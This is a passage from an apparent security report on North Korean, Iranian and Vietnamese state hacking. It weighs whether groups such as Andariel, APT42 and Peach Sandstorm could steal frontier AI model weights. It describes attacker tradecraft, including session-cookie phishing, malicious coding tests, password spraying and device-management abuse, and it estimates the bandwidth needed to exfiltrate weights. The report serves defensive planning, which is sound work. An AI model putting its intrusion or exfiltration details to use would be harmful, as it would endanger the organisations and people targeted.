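| Three defence contractors, one Taiwanese and two South Korean | 2023 | not stated | part of a collection of over 250 GB | Designs for tanks, fighter jets, rockets and torpedoes |

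The hackers typically entered through known flaws. At the two air force bases they exploited Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used software component that had become public about four months earlier, in December 2021. At the satellite maker they used an administrator's account and the company's own digital certificates. They used the same malicious script against NASA and the contractors in Michigan and Oregon, so they could attack several victims without much new work.

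The indictment's claims are allegations. The State Department offered up to $10 million for help in finding Rim on the day the Justice Department announced the indictment. Its details about dates, servers and payments suggest that investigators had access to the hackers' accounts, some of which they seized. That makes the amounts of stolen data it lists more credible than the 100 terabytes that the Sony hackers claimed to have taken in 2014.

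### How the thefts compare with model weights

The files from the Oregon contractor took up almost twice as much space as Kimi K3, which is 1.56 terabytes, and more than half the space the model would need at sixteen bits per parameter. Copying them over a month would have required an average speed of about 9 megabits per second. The other amounts in the indictment add up to about 300 gigabytes, or a fifth of Kimi K3. Andariel has therefore allegedly copied a frontier model's worth of data once, and its other known thefts were far smaller.

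An interrupted theft of documents is also more useful than an interrupted theft of weights. A thief who loses access halfway through copying a contractor's files still has half of them, and any one drawing may be useful, but a model with half its weights missing is close to worthless. Weights are easier to find, however, because they sit together in a few very large files, whereas Andariel had to search many folders and servers for anything of military interest.

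A large theft can contain little of value. The Justice Department describes the stolen American material as unclassified, and some of it as old or limited. It does not claim that any of it improved a North Korean weapon. The designs from Taiwan and South Korea may have been more useful, but the indictment does not describe what North Korea did with them.

### South Korea's atomic research institute

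On 14 May 2021 hackers entered the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's network through a flaw in its VPN server. Cimpanu (2021), in *North Korean hackers breach South Korea's atomic research agency through VPN bug*, reports that they connected from 13 IP addresses, one of which had links to Kimsuky. The institute at first denied the break-in and later apologised for the denial. South Korea's National Intelligence Service presumed from the hackers' methods that they were North Korean. This attribution is weaker than the one for Bybit because it rests on one IP address and familiar methods.

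According to Na, in *NIS*, the intelligence service told members of parliament that North Korea had access for about 12 days and that no sensitive information had leaked. The Diplomat (2021) reports a narrower assurance, covering only the "most sensitive information", a term the service did not define. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of South Korean nuclear research center* (2021) gives a milder account, in which the institute removed malicious code from the VPN before it could run. Both accounts could be true, since an intruder who can log in through a VPN may not need malware to read files.

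Nobody has shown that the intrusion helped North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. Lim Jong-in, a South Korean cyber defence specialist, told ABC News that North Korea may already know a lot about making nuclear weapons but is weak on nuclear power. He thought it would want the institute's data on power plants, including small reactors.

Hackers also took some data from South Korea's fusion and aerospace research institutes around that time, Na reports. In June 2021 suspected North Koreans broke into Korea Aerospace Industries, which held confidential rocket engine technology for South Korea's first home-built space launcher. SpaceNews reports that the intelligence service had warned the company to take precautions such as changing its passwords, but the company allegedly did not.

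### A Russian missile maker

NPO Mashinostroyeniya, near Moscow, designs missiles and military spacecraft, including the Zircon hypersonic missile. North Korean hackers had access to its network for at least five months, from late 2021 to May 2022, even though it would have been an obvious target for North Korea and its position in Russia's arms industry gave it more reason than most contractors to expect foreign spies.

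The security company SentinelOne found the intrusion in emails leaked from the missile maker, according to Hegel and Milenkoski's *Comrades in Arms*. A member of the missile maker's IT staff had accidentally exposed the emails while uploading evidence of the attack to a website for security researchers. Two outside specialists confirmed for Reuters that the emails were genuine.

The emails led Hegel and Milenkoski to two sets of North Korean tools. ScarCruft, which mainly spies on individuals and organisations, controlled the email server, while a Lazarus backdoor was on Windows computers inside the network. The backdoor could pass instructions from one infected computer to another, so the hackers may have reached much of the network. Hegel and Milenkoski could not establish how ScarCruft got into the email server. They thought the two groups might have been sharing access, or that North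 Korea might have considered the company important enough to assign to more than one team.

Staff noticed the intrusion when they saw unexplained traffic leaving the network. The hackers shut down their own servers the same day, which suggests they were watching the operation closely. The company spent the next month asking its antivirus supplier why the product had missed the intrusion.

Reuters could not determine whether the hackers took any files, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post. The missile researcher Jeffrey Lewis thought the company's method of fuelling missiles at the factory and sealing them shut would be the most useful thing to steal. But North Korea announced in late 2021, at about the time the hackers got in, that it was doing this, so stolen documents are unlikely to have been the source of the idea, though they could have helped improve the method. Another missile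 specialist, Markus Schiller, said North Korea would need much more than plans to build a Zircon.

A copied AI model would take far less work to use than stolen missile files, so the lack of any visible benefit from those files is only weak evidence that stolen weights would be useless to North Korea.

### The Dream Job campaign

Operation Dream Job uses the same fake job offers as several of the cryptocurrency thefts, but it most often targets aerospace and defence companies. ESET's *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* also lists engineering, technology and media companies as targets.

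In 2025 Lazarus hackers attacked three European defence companies with fake job offers and a tampered PDF reader, according to Help Net Security's *How Lazarus Group used fake job ads*. The malware gave them full control of an infected computer. It first appeared in October 2022, disguised as a job offer from Airbus, so the group kept much the same method for at least two and a half years.

One of the companies makes at least two types of drone used in Ukraine. According to TechRadar's *North Korean hackers target European defense firms with dream job scam*, ESET's Peter Kálnai thinks the campaign was at least partly an attempt to steal drone designs and manufacturing know-how. He bases this on the choice of victims and on a reference to drones in the malware. This is good evidence of what the hackers were after, but it does not show that they got it or that it helped North Korea build a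 drone.

The hackers added a Windows zero-day in 2026. Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) describes attacks on defence organisations in Europe, India and Brazil, again with fake jobs and tampered PDF software. The zero-day gave the malware the highest level of control over the computer and let it hide from security products, but the hackers still relied on the job offer to get their software onto the machine. SecurityWeek's *Fresh Windows Zero-Day Exploited in North Korean Cyberattacks* dates the campaign to early 2026, and CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity service, dates Check Point's report to 11 August. The hackers may have been active for about half a year before the public learned of the campaign. Check Point's summary does not mention any stolen files or say how long the hackers stayed in a victim's network.

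Paganini (2026) adds in *North Korean Lazarus Group Uses Windows Zero-Day in Operation Dream Job* that the recruiters claimed to represent the American arms maker Lockheed Martin. They controlled their malware almost entirely through hijacked legitimate servers. A company that blocks only suspicious addresses might let such traffic through, but a limit on the total data leaving its network would still work.

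### Would they steal weights if asked?

North Korea's hackers steal missile and submarine designs because their government wants them, so it seems reasonable to expect that they would steal model weights if the government asked. The best evidence is the NPO Mashinostroyeniya case, in which two North Korean groups broke into a carefully chosen company in Russia, one of North Korea's few friends. Diplomatic caution is therefore unlikely to protect an American AI developer.

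Andariel's thefts are weaker evidence of hacking to order. The group attacked whichever servers had known flaws, then searched them for anything military. Its choice of victims may reflect who had failed to update their software as much as what Kim wanted. On RAND's scale, untargeted attacks like these count only as OC2. Hackers asked for "something about uranium processing" can choose among hundreds of contractors, universities and agencies in many countries. But only a handful of companies hold frontier weights, so hackers who fail at one have few others to try.

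Most of the known victims also seem to have had ordinary security. They left known flaws unpatched for months, ignored advice to change passwords or failed to notice terabytes leaving the network. American defence contractors keep classified work on separate systems, and the indictment does not allege that Andariel reached any of those systems. Prompt server updates would close Andariel's usual route into a frontier developer, but not the route that Dream Job hackers use. The developer cannot isolate its weights as fully as contractors isolate classified files, because the servers that answer customers need the weights.

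The evidence that North Korea would try to steal weights is therefore stronger than the evidence that it could succeed. Its hackers would probably try if the country's leaders asked for weights, and the Oregon theft suggests that they could copy enough data from a company that did not limit or closely watch its outgoing traffic. None of these cases shows them taking a large, closely guarded file from a company that limited its outgoing traffic and watched it closely.

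## Iranian impersonation of journalists, academics and recruiters

Iranian hackers, like North Korean ones, often gain access by pretending to be someone else. For years they posed mostly as journalists and academics to steal the passwords of people whose correspondence interested the Iranian government. More recently, some have posed as recruiters and sent malware to software engineers, whose access to systems makes them more useful targets for stealing model weights.

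### How APT42 takes over an account

Researchers link the hacking group Charming Kitten to the intelligence arm of the Revolutionary Guards. The group is also called APT42, TA453, Mint Sandstorm and Educated Manticore. TechRadar's *The most powerful weapon is not always a missile* notes that it relies on deception rather than software flaws and has targeted company employees as well as officials and researchers.

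A typical operation begins with a harmless message from someone posing as a journalist or scholar who asks for an interview or an opinion on a draft. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that the hackers sometimes bring several invented people into one conversation. A polite reply from a second "colleague" makes the first seem more real.

The hackers can correspond with a target for weeks before sending a link to a supposed video call or shared document. The link leads to a copy of a familiar login page. When the target types a password there, the hackers enter it on the real site, which asks for a one-time code. The target types the code into the fake page, and the hackers use it before it expires. The real site then gives the hackers' browser a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps them logged in without the password.

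The hackers can use one stolen account to deceive their next target. Microsoft found that in June 2024 the group emailed an official on an American presidential campaign from the hijacked account of a former senior adviser.

### Israeli professors and security specialists in 2025

Soon after Israel and Iran went to war in June 2025, APT42 approached computer science professors at leading Israeli universities and well-known security specialists. Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) describes how the hackers posed as invented employees of cybersecurity companies in emails and WhatsApp messages. They moved faster than the group sometimes does, and one message cited the war as a reason to meet urgently and suggested meeting in Tel Aviv. Check Point thought this suggestion might have been meant to get the target to agree quickly to an online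 meeting, but could not rule out a plan that went beyond hacking.

The hackers asked for the target's email address, then sent a link to a fake Google page with the address already filled in. The page could imitate most of the ways Google checks a login, including text messages, authenticator apps and approval prompts on a phone. It also sent the hackers every key the target pressed, even if the target never submitted anything. The group used more than 130 domains for these pages and the servers behind them.

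Check Point Research reports that the group's long-running operation against Israelis has compromised some journalists' accounts, but it gives no example of a professor or security specialist who lost one. One target noticed that an email from "Sara Noviminski" was signed "Sarah Novominski", and another refused to use a link because it asked for login details. These examples probably make the hackers look less successful than they were, since people who were fooled may never have found out and so couldn't report it.

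Nothing published suggests that the hackers wanted AI research. They may have been more interested in what these specialists knew about Israel's cyber defences. Iranian hackers also approached American academics and foreign policy experts on Iran between June and August 2025, again starting with harmless conversations, according to ThreatCluster. Researchers track those hackers separately, as UNK_SmudgedSerpent.

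### How often academics fall for it

The best figures on how often such impersonation succeeds come from an older Iranian campaign. In 2018 American prosecutors charged nine people linked to the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company. They alleged that its hackers posed as colleagues from other universities, wrote to professors expressing interest in their recent articles, and included links to copies of the login pages of the professors' own universities. The hackers targeted about 100,000 professors' accounts and got into about 8,000.

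If 20 engineers at an AI developer each had the same 8 per cent chance of being deceived, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would be deceived would be 81 per cent. The true figure for AI developers is probably lower, because many universities at that time required only a password and professors had little reason to expect spies.

The prosecutors also alleged that the hackers took more than 30 terabytes of data, about 19 times the size of Kimi K3's weights, from some 320 universities over more than four years. That is an average of roughly 100 gigabytes per university. The campaign shows that Iranian hackers can collect and store as much data as a frontier model contains, but it provides little evidence that they could copy one from a single victim.

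The Justice Department unsealed new and updated charges in the Mabna case in August 2026, according to *DOJ unseals new charges against 17 hackers in Iran-backed campaign* (Vicens, 2026). The article also reports that Mabna worked for the Revolutionary Guards and for other Iranian government and university clients. Those clients give Iran an established way to pass stolen research to people who can use it.

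### Fake recruiters and infected meeting software

Iranian hackers have also run fake recruitment businesses. Arab News' *Iran operated fake human-resources firm to root out unfriendly spies, researchers say* (2024) describes one that targeted security officials in Iran, Syria and Lebanon, apparently to find people willing to work for Iran's enemies. Mandiant loosely connected the firm to APT42.

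A different Iranian group uses job offers to get malware onto engineers' computers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls it Screening Serpens and described its recent attacks in May 2026. Its other names include UNC1549, Nimbus Manticore and Mirage Kitten, according to Mondaq.

In February 2026 the group approached a job seeker in the Middle East's technology sector. The hackers sent a deliberately broken link that looked like a page on a well-known employment site. Unit 42 thinks this gave them an excuse to offer a download, which contained malware. In March they sent out detailed job descriptions in the name of a global airline, including one for a senior software engineer. They also sent a "hiring portal" that infected the recipient's computer.

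The hackers first sent a target in Israel genuine links to video calls, probably to build trust, and then a link to a copy of the meeting service's page. Anyone who tried to join the call there downloaded malware packaged with the real installer.

The malware let the hackers run commands, load more programs and copy files. It used a legitimate settings file to switch off a Windows log that security products rely on. In April the hackers added a command that sends large files in pieces. The command would help someone copying model weights, but it is a common feature.

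Each target's malware received commands from its own set of addresses, mostly in Microsoft's Azure cloud. For one American target, the addresses imitated companies in technology, cybersecurity and AI. The imitation was probably camouflage, so it is weak evidence that the group was attacking AI companies. Mondaq adds that the hackers sometimes put the victim organisation's name in the address, which would make the traffic hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic at a company that uses Azure.

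In April the group tried a method that required no conversation with its targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target US Aviation with Phishing and SEO Poisoning Campaign* describes a counterfeit download page for SQL Developer, an Oracle database tool. The hackers pushed the page up the search results on Bing and DuckDuckGo. In June, a Binance engineer picked up malware in much the same way when he searched for an AI coding tool. Check Point told The Hacker News (2026) that Iran's war with the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February, had sped up the group's work.

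Lyngaas reports in *Iranian hackers are targeting aviation, oil and gas companies in espionage scheme* that Unit 42 does not believe the hackers breached any of the oil, gas or aviation firms they targeted. It believes they breached some other targets, which it would not name. Unit 42 identified most of the targets from copies of the malware uploaded to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files. These uploads are better evidence of where the malware turned up than of what the hackers did afterwards, so neither the failures nor the successes are firmly established.

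### Mirage Kitten's coding tests

Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, reported in September that the same group had begun sending coding tests containing malicious code to software engineers in aviation and financial technology. The hackers posed on LinkedIn as recruiters from major technology companies. They gave candidates one to three hours to complete the test and told them not to use AI coding assistants. Kaspersky thinks these assistants would probably have detected the malicious code.

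it-daily's *Hackers Spread Malware via Fake Coding Tests* describes one test, in which candidates had to fix the visible part of an invented project management tool. The instructions said that the server part had no bugs, presumably so that nobody would spend time reading it.

The group's earlier malware ran only on Windows, but the new programs also run on macOS and Linux, which many AI engineers use. One of them, NodeRabbit, can alter a developer's code repositories so that the malware starts again whenever the developer saves or merges code. The other, PollCat, prompts for a password that only the "recruiter" can supply, which would make it harder for a security researcher who found the file to see what it did.

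Kaspersky says the hackers targeted Egypt, Ethiopia and Afghanistan, and that it also detected related malware in countries including Germany, Israel, India and Ireland. It names no victims and describes no stolen data. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024, so the lack of American cases in its findings is weak evidence that there were none.

The tests closely resemble the one that North Korean hackers sent to a Binance engineer, so Iranian hackers could probably infect an engineer's laptop at an AI developer. In these cases, however, they have not shown that they can move from a laptop to a company's other computers and cloud systems, as the North Koreans did at Binance.

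### AI specialists as targets

Hackers already use this kind of impersonation against people who work on AI, though the clearest recent case is Chinese. *Hallucinating Credibility* (October 2026), by the email security company Proofpoint, describes a China-aligned group that Proofpoint calls TA419.

According to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee in February 2026 and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military's use of Claude. In July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. The emails invited people to join a nonexistent advisory committee or to contribute to a Senate report. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake Microsoft file-sharing page. The page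 passed passwords and one-time codes to the real Microsoft site and was built to capture the resulting session cookie.

Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* reports that the group targeted fewer than ten people. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official, who thought the email from "Parker" was slightly off and checked with others in the field. Proofpoint has not said whether anyone lost an account. It thinks the choice of targets suggests an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone".

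An earlier campaign targeted AI developers more directly. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reports that a Chinese-speaking group sent malware to fewer than ten people connected to one leading American AI organisation. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* says the group's targets included OpenAI employees.

Neither campaign needed resources that only China has. TA419 adapted a free public tool to build its fake login window, and APT42 was using comparable pages more than a year earlier. Iranian hackers could use the same approach against AI specialists with little extra work, but no public report yet shows them doing so.

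### What a researcher's account would open

An intruder with a researcher's work account could see much the same things as a North Korean hired under a false name, including who manages the model servers. The intruder could then write to those people as the researcher and ask them to run some code. The request would come from a real colleague's address, without the spelling mistakes and odd senders that gave APT42 away in Israel.

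APT42 usually targets private accounts, though they are less useful than work accounts. A private account may contain years of correspondence with colleagues, and the hackers can use it to reset passwords on other services. If the researcher has let a browser save work passwords to a private Google account, the hackers may get those too.

Neither kind of account should be enough to copy a frontier model if the developer restricts access to the weights. Without such restrictions, the login of a single engineer who can access the weights could be enough.

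### Why login keys stop only some of these attacks

A hardware security key, or a passkey (a similar key stored on a phone or computer), would defeat the fake login pages that APT42 and TA419 use. The real site sends a random number, the browser adds the address of the page the user is visiting, and the key signs both. On a fake page the address is wrong, so the hackers get nothing that the real site will accept. ITPro reports that Proofpoint recommends this kind of login to TA419's likely targets. The login steps Check Point Research found in APT42's fake pages included neither kind of key.

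A key cannot protect an account if the user's computer already runs the hackers' malware. The hackers can wait for the user to log in and then copy the session cookie, much as the Bybit thieves took a developer's active access tokens. The table shows which attacks each kind of login would stop.

| Login | Fake login page | Malware on the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Password and one-time code | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
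| Key, with a password and code as a fallback | Stops it only if the user refuses the fallback | Does not stop it |
| Key only | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| Key only, with the session tied to that computer | Stops it | Prevents use of a copied cookie elsewhere, but the hackers can still work through the infected computer |

A developer that buys security keys for its staff has to turn off older login methods, because a hacker can use a fake login page to claim that the key isn't working and ask for a code instead. The developer also needs a strict procedure for lost keys, because a hacker who can impersonate a professor can impersonate an employee who has lost a key.

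Using a separate computer for work on model weights would protect against fake recruiters better than a security key would. A recruiter's coding test could then infect an engineer's everyday laptop without giving the hackers a session on the model servers.

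## Iranian attacks on cloud accounts and wartime sabotage

One Iranian group has entered companies' cloud accounts by guessing employees' passwords, without needing to deceive anyone, and copied data from some of the companies. Other Iranian groups have stepped up open sabotage since the war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In March, one of them wiped tens of thousands of devices at an American maker of medical equipment.

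### Password spraying by Peach Sandstorm

Peach Sandstorm is Microsoft's name for a group whose activity overlaps with that of the group other security companies call APT33. Microsoft believes Peach Sandstorm works for the Revolutionary Guards. In February 2023 the group began trying passwords at thousands of organisations. Microsoft (2023) thought the group was probably gathering intelligence, mainly on satellite and defence companies and to a lesser extent on drug makers.

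The method, password spraying, avoids the lockouts that login systems often impose after several wrong passwords. The hackers try one common password, or a short list, against many accounts, so that no single account has enough failed logins to lock. They need only one employee to have chosen a password they try. If one account in a thousand uses it, a company with 3,000 accounts has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of having at least one vulnerable account.

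Microsoft's *Peach Sandstorm password spray campaigns enable intelligence collection at high-value targets* says the hackers got into an account in only "a small number of cases" and copied data out in a small number of intrusions. Microsoft gave no figures, and a small share of several thousand organisations could still be dozens of victims. A year later, Microsoft wrote that the group's past password spraying had been highly successful at reaching "targets of interest". The hackers may have tried harder against the organisations they cared about.

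Password spraying leaves failed logins across the company, which a security team can spot if it looks at all accounts together. The hackers hid their location with the anonymity network Tor, but in late May and June 2023 they worked almost entirely between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Iranian time.

### Inside the cloud directory

Once the hackers had a login, they could explore the victim's cloud directory, which lists its users, devices and permissions. In some break-ins, they copied directory data with publicly available tools that security teams also use.

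The hackers then set up ways to return. They created new subscriptions, which are accounts for renting computing power, inside some victims' Azure environments. They also used Azure Arc, a service for managing a company's own computers from Microsoft's cloud, to connect a victim's device to a subscription they controlled. This let them manage the victim's computers from that subscription.

In March 2023 they tried a more ambitious attack, which targets the login servers that some companies run themselves. Such a server confirms employees' identities to Microsoft's cloud by signing a digital statement. A hacker who steals the server's private keys can forge that statement and sign in as anyone. An employee's hardware security key would not prevent this, because a forged statement skips the step that requires it. Microsoft advises companies to guard these servers as closely as their most critical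 systems, or to move their logins to its cloud service.

Microsoft called many of these cloud methods "materially more sophisticated" than the group's earlier work. They are also closer to what someone stealing model weights would need than the password guessing that preceded them.

### Servers paid for by someone else

In August 2024 Microsoft reported that the group was password-spraying universities to get servers for attacks on other targets. The hackers used compromised accounts to open Azure subscriptions or take over existing ones. They also opened student subscriptions with their own email accounts. They used these subscriptions to run servers that controlled their malware, which they used that year against satellite, communications, oil and gas, and government targets in the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

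Rented cloud accounts could also weaken a developer's limits on outgoing data. If a developer stores weights with a cloud provider, a thief with permission to read them might copy them to another account at the same provider without sending anything through the developer's network. For the limits to work, the developer would have to count such copies as outgoing data. Microsoft does not describe Peach Sandstorm doing this.

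### Controls that stop spraying

A company can stop most password spraying with basic measures, such as rejecting common passwords when employees choose them and requiring a second step at login. It also has to switch off older login protocols that don't support a second step, or hackers will use those instead. Passkeys and security keys replace the password, so hackers have nothing to guess.

If hackers have already taken over an account, the company must end its open sessions and undo any changes they made to its second login step, such as adding their own phone, as well as changing the password.

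Frontier developers presumably have most of these measures in place. By August 2024 Microsoft was also introducing a mandatory second login step for all Azure accounts. The group's success in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about whether it could get into a frontier developer, but it shows what the hackers could do with a login obtained some other way.

### The attack on Stryker

Stryker makes surgical and hospital equipment and has about 56,000 employees. On 11 March 2026 hackers disrupted its ordering, manufacturing and shipping worldwide. Krebs on Security (2026) cited Irish news reports that the company had sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported that shipping delays had forced hospitals to reschedule some operations that relied on implants made for individual patients.

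The hackers appear to have used Microsoft Intune, a service companies use to manage employees' computers and phones. Intune lets an administrator remotely erase a lost or stolen device. According to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, a source told the security news site BleepingComputer that the hackers took over an administrator's account and used it to create another with the highest level of access. They then wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, according to a copy of BleepingComputer's article on the site Fixed Intel. Stryker has confirmed the attack, but these details come from unnamed sources.

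A group calling itself Handala claimed responsibility. Eight days later, the US Justice Department seized the group's website and said Iran's Ministry of Intelligence controlled it. The FBI had used Iranian network addresses and shared methods to connect the site to others used by the ministry. Employees also reported seeing Handala's logo on their login pages. This evidence makes the link to Iran fairly strong, although the Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how the FBI knew who had carried out the attack.

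Handala's own figures deserve less trust. It claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 devices, taken 50 terabytes of data and shut offices in 79 countries, but Stryker says it has employees in only 61. Fifty terabytes would be 32 times the size of Kimi K3's weights. BleepingComputer reported that investigators had found no sign of data leaving the network, but The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* says Handala posted information stolen from Stryker, so the hackers may have taken some data.

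Stryker at first said it had found no malware. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 23 March, it said the hackers had used a malicious file to hide their activity. This suggests they took some care to avoid detection before the wiping began, but Stryker did not say in its updates that month how long the hackers had been in its systems. The company was fully operational again by 9 April, according to MassDevice, though the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter results.

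CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, responded by urging companies to tighten control of their device-management systems. Its recommendations include requiring a second administrator's approval before anyone wipes devices, installs programs or runs scripts on them, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy.

The last two powers on that list are more worrying for an AI developer. An intruder who can erase every laptop can also install a program on a few chosen engineers' laptops, as North Korean hackers did through JumpCloud in 2023. The hackers who broke into Stryker chose to cause damage, but they could have used the same account for spying.

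### Water systems, freezers and ships

Another Iranian group, CyberAv3ngers, attacks industrial equipment, usually the programmable logic controllers (small computers) that run pumps, valves and alarms. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes a long campaign against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. The hackers used to deface operators' screens but have since moved on to manipulating safety controls.

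The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) dates the campaign from February 2025 to August 2026, so it began a year before the war. The group first attacked one manufacturer's controllers and later those of several. The research company DomainTools, cited in the article, links the group to the Revolutionary Guards.

Other attacks are harder to attribute to Iran. In October 2026 hackers tampered with refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets, forcing units to heat and defrost continuously to spoil the food. The Hacker News says CyberAv3ngers has been "implicated". Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal*, reports more cautiously that the security company Recorded Future believes the group or an affiliate is probably behind two recent waves of attacks on European industrial systems. But Recorded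 Future has not independently tied the servers it tracks to the refrigeration attacks.

| Attack | Suspect | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Stryker, March 2026 | Handala, for the Ministry of Intelligence | Fairly strong: the US government says the ministry ran the website that claimed the attack |
| American and British water and energy controllers, 2025–2026 | CyberAv3ngers | Fairly strong: Unit 42 attributes the campaign to the group |
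| Tank readers at American petrol stations, spring 2026 | Iranian hackers | Suspected: Lyngaas reports that they are a top suspect |
| American water treatment plants and freezers at military shops, summer 2026 | Iranian hackers | Suspected |
| French supermarkets, October 2026, and a wider European wave in November | CyberAv3ngers or an affiliate | Suspected: Recorded Future has not tied its servers to the attacks |
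| Up to 50 commercial ships, 2026 | Iranian hackers | Under investigation |

In August, the US Treasury sanctioned some of the hackers who work for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence over break-ins at American infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026).

### Sabotage and quiet theft need different skills

A saboteur needs only access and a willingness to use it, while someone slowly copying model weights would also have to stay unnoticed until the copying was finished. CyberAv3ngers looks for industrial controllers exposed to the internet and sends them instructions in the normal format, so it doesn't have to break into a guarded network or hide in one. Stryker was a harder target, but the wiping revealed the intruders to everyone in the company. Palo Alto Networks described Handala's recent work as "quick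 and dirty".

In July 2022 hackers working for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence knocked some Albanian government services offline, apparently because the country supported an Iranian opposition group. CISA later found that the hackers had been in the government's networks for more than a year and had access to its email, according to The Record. A thief could copy the weights of Kimi K3 in a year at only 0.4 megabits per second. But an AI developer is probably much better guarded than Albania's government was, and weights take up far more space than emails.

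MuddyWater, which also works for the ministry, has continued to spy in 2026. Help Net Security's *Iran-linked APT targets US critical sectors with new backdoors* (2026) reports that from early February the group was in the networks of an American bank, an airport, and the Israeli branch of an American software company that supplies the defence industry. The hackers tried to copy the software company's data to a commercial cloud storage service. The Russian news site CNews (2026), citing the security companies Symantec and Carbon Black, says the group has attacked at least nine organisations in nine countries this year. It spent at least a week in the network of a large South Korean electronics maker.

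Copying Kimi K3's weights in a week would take about 21 megabits per second, which a company that measured its outgoing traffic ought to notice. In at least one attack, MuddyWater uploaded stolen data to a public file-sharing site, and a developer could block such sites on any computer near the weights. None of these reports describes a theft as large as the three terabytes that North Korea's Andariel allegedly took from one American contractor. Iran's hackers have shown they can stay inside a network, but they have not publicly shown they can take a very large file from a single victim.

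### How the war affected Iran's hackers

In March 2026 Israel's military claimed to have struck a compound that housed Iran's cyber warfare headquarters. Lyngaas reports that it was unclear whether the strike killed any hackers. Israeli officials also claimed that air strikes had killed several of Handala's leaders. But Handala had a new website soon after the American seizure. Ari Ben Am, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told CP24 (2026) that earlier takedowns had "never slowed them down significantly". A website takes few people to run, though, so its return is a poor measure of what the group lost.

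Iran's own internet restrictions may have slowed its hackers more than the bombing did. The Hacker News' *Infy Hackers Resume Operations with New C2 Servers After Iran Internet Blackout* (2026) describes a group that stopped maintaining its servers on 8 January, the day the government cut off the internet in response to protests, and set up new ones on 26 January. A similar slowdown seems to have happened on a larger scale once the war began. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Exploit Iran War to Target Maritime and Energy Companies* reports that the security company ESET saw less activity from Iran's established groups and more from proxies and pro-Iran volunteers.

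The decline did not last. ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026), covering April to September, says that MuddyWater and part of another long-running group, OilRig, had resumed operations, mostly against Israel. ESET also found new malware, a sign that some teams were still developing their tools.

Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told Sabin that both the ability of Iran's hackers and their willingness to use it had changed, and called this "a different level". The public evidence supports him more clearly on willingness. Sean Tufts of Claroty, a company that protects industrial equipment, thinks politics has driven the rise in industrial attacks more than AI has, and that the hackers have "taken the gloves off". CyberAv3ngers has learned to attack more kinds of controller, and Recorded Future found signs that it was building AI into its operations, but neither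 development is much evidence of whether it could steal from a well-guarded company.

Another internet blackout would not necessarily interrupt a theft of model weights. Malware that sends files to a rented server outside Iran can keep running without anyone in Tehran online, and the hackers could collect the files later. They would be less able to respond if the developer discovered them or changed its defences while they were offline.

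## Vietnam's APT32 and hacking services that states can buy

APT32, also known as OceanLotus, is a hacking group that many researchers link to Vietnam's government. It has broken into foreign companies since at least 2014 and writes much of its own malware. States without such a group can buy some of the same abilities from spyware makers, exploit brokers and criminals.

### Foreign companies with business in Vietnam

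The American security company FireEye named APT32 in May 2017, after connecting twelve earlier intrusions. It listed private companies that the group had attacked in Vietnam, Germany, the Philippines, China and the United States, many of which had offices or plans in Vietnam. For example, the hackers broke into a European company in 2014 before it built a factory in Vietnam, and FireEye found their malware at a hotel developer that planned to expand there (BloombergQuint, 2017).

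A typical attack began with an emailed document that appeared to be damaged. It displayed a fake error message to get the reader to enable macros, small programs inside the document that then installed two backdoors. One was usually APT32's own and the other a commercial tool, so the hackers still had access if defenders found only one. They tracked their emails with software made for sales teams to see who had opened them. FireEye's investigators suspected that the hackers also used links inside the documents to detect when a security company was examining them.

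The hackers took trade secrets, records of confidential conversations and schedules, according to CyberScoop's *This hacking group with suspected ties to the Vietnamese government*. FireEye analyst Nick Carr told CyberScoop that "their capabilities surprised us", although some of the malware relied on publicly known flaws and worked only on older systems.

FireEye thought the hackers' motives varied. The stolen information could have helped Vietnamese competitors, the police or anti-corruption investigators. SecurityWeek reported that some intrusions seemed intended to check whether a company was obeying Vietnamese regulations. FireEye linked the group to the government largely because its victims matched Vietnam's interests, which is weaker evidence than the Pyongyang address that Mandiant found in the JumpCloud case. Vietnam's foreign ministry denied the accusation.

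Cybereason's *Operation Cobalt Kitty* describes a deeper intrusion at an unnamed global corporation in Asia. The hackers sent deceptive emails to senior managers and eventually controlled more than 40 computers and servers, including the domain controller, which manages logins across a Windows network. They stayed for at least a year and kept returning with new tools after defenders shut down some of their servers. Hackers with that much time and control could probably find the engineers who have access to a model's weights. They could then log in as those engineers, unless the developer manages logins to its model servers separately from those to its office network.

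### BMW, Hyundai and Toyota

In December 2019 the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk reported that hackers, probably APT32, had entered BMW's network that spring. They used a fake website for BMW's Thai branch to get malware onto one computer, then spread to others, according to the trade newspaper Automobilwoche. BMW's security staff noticed them but let them continue for months to see how they worked. The company disconnected the infected computers in early December.

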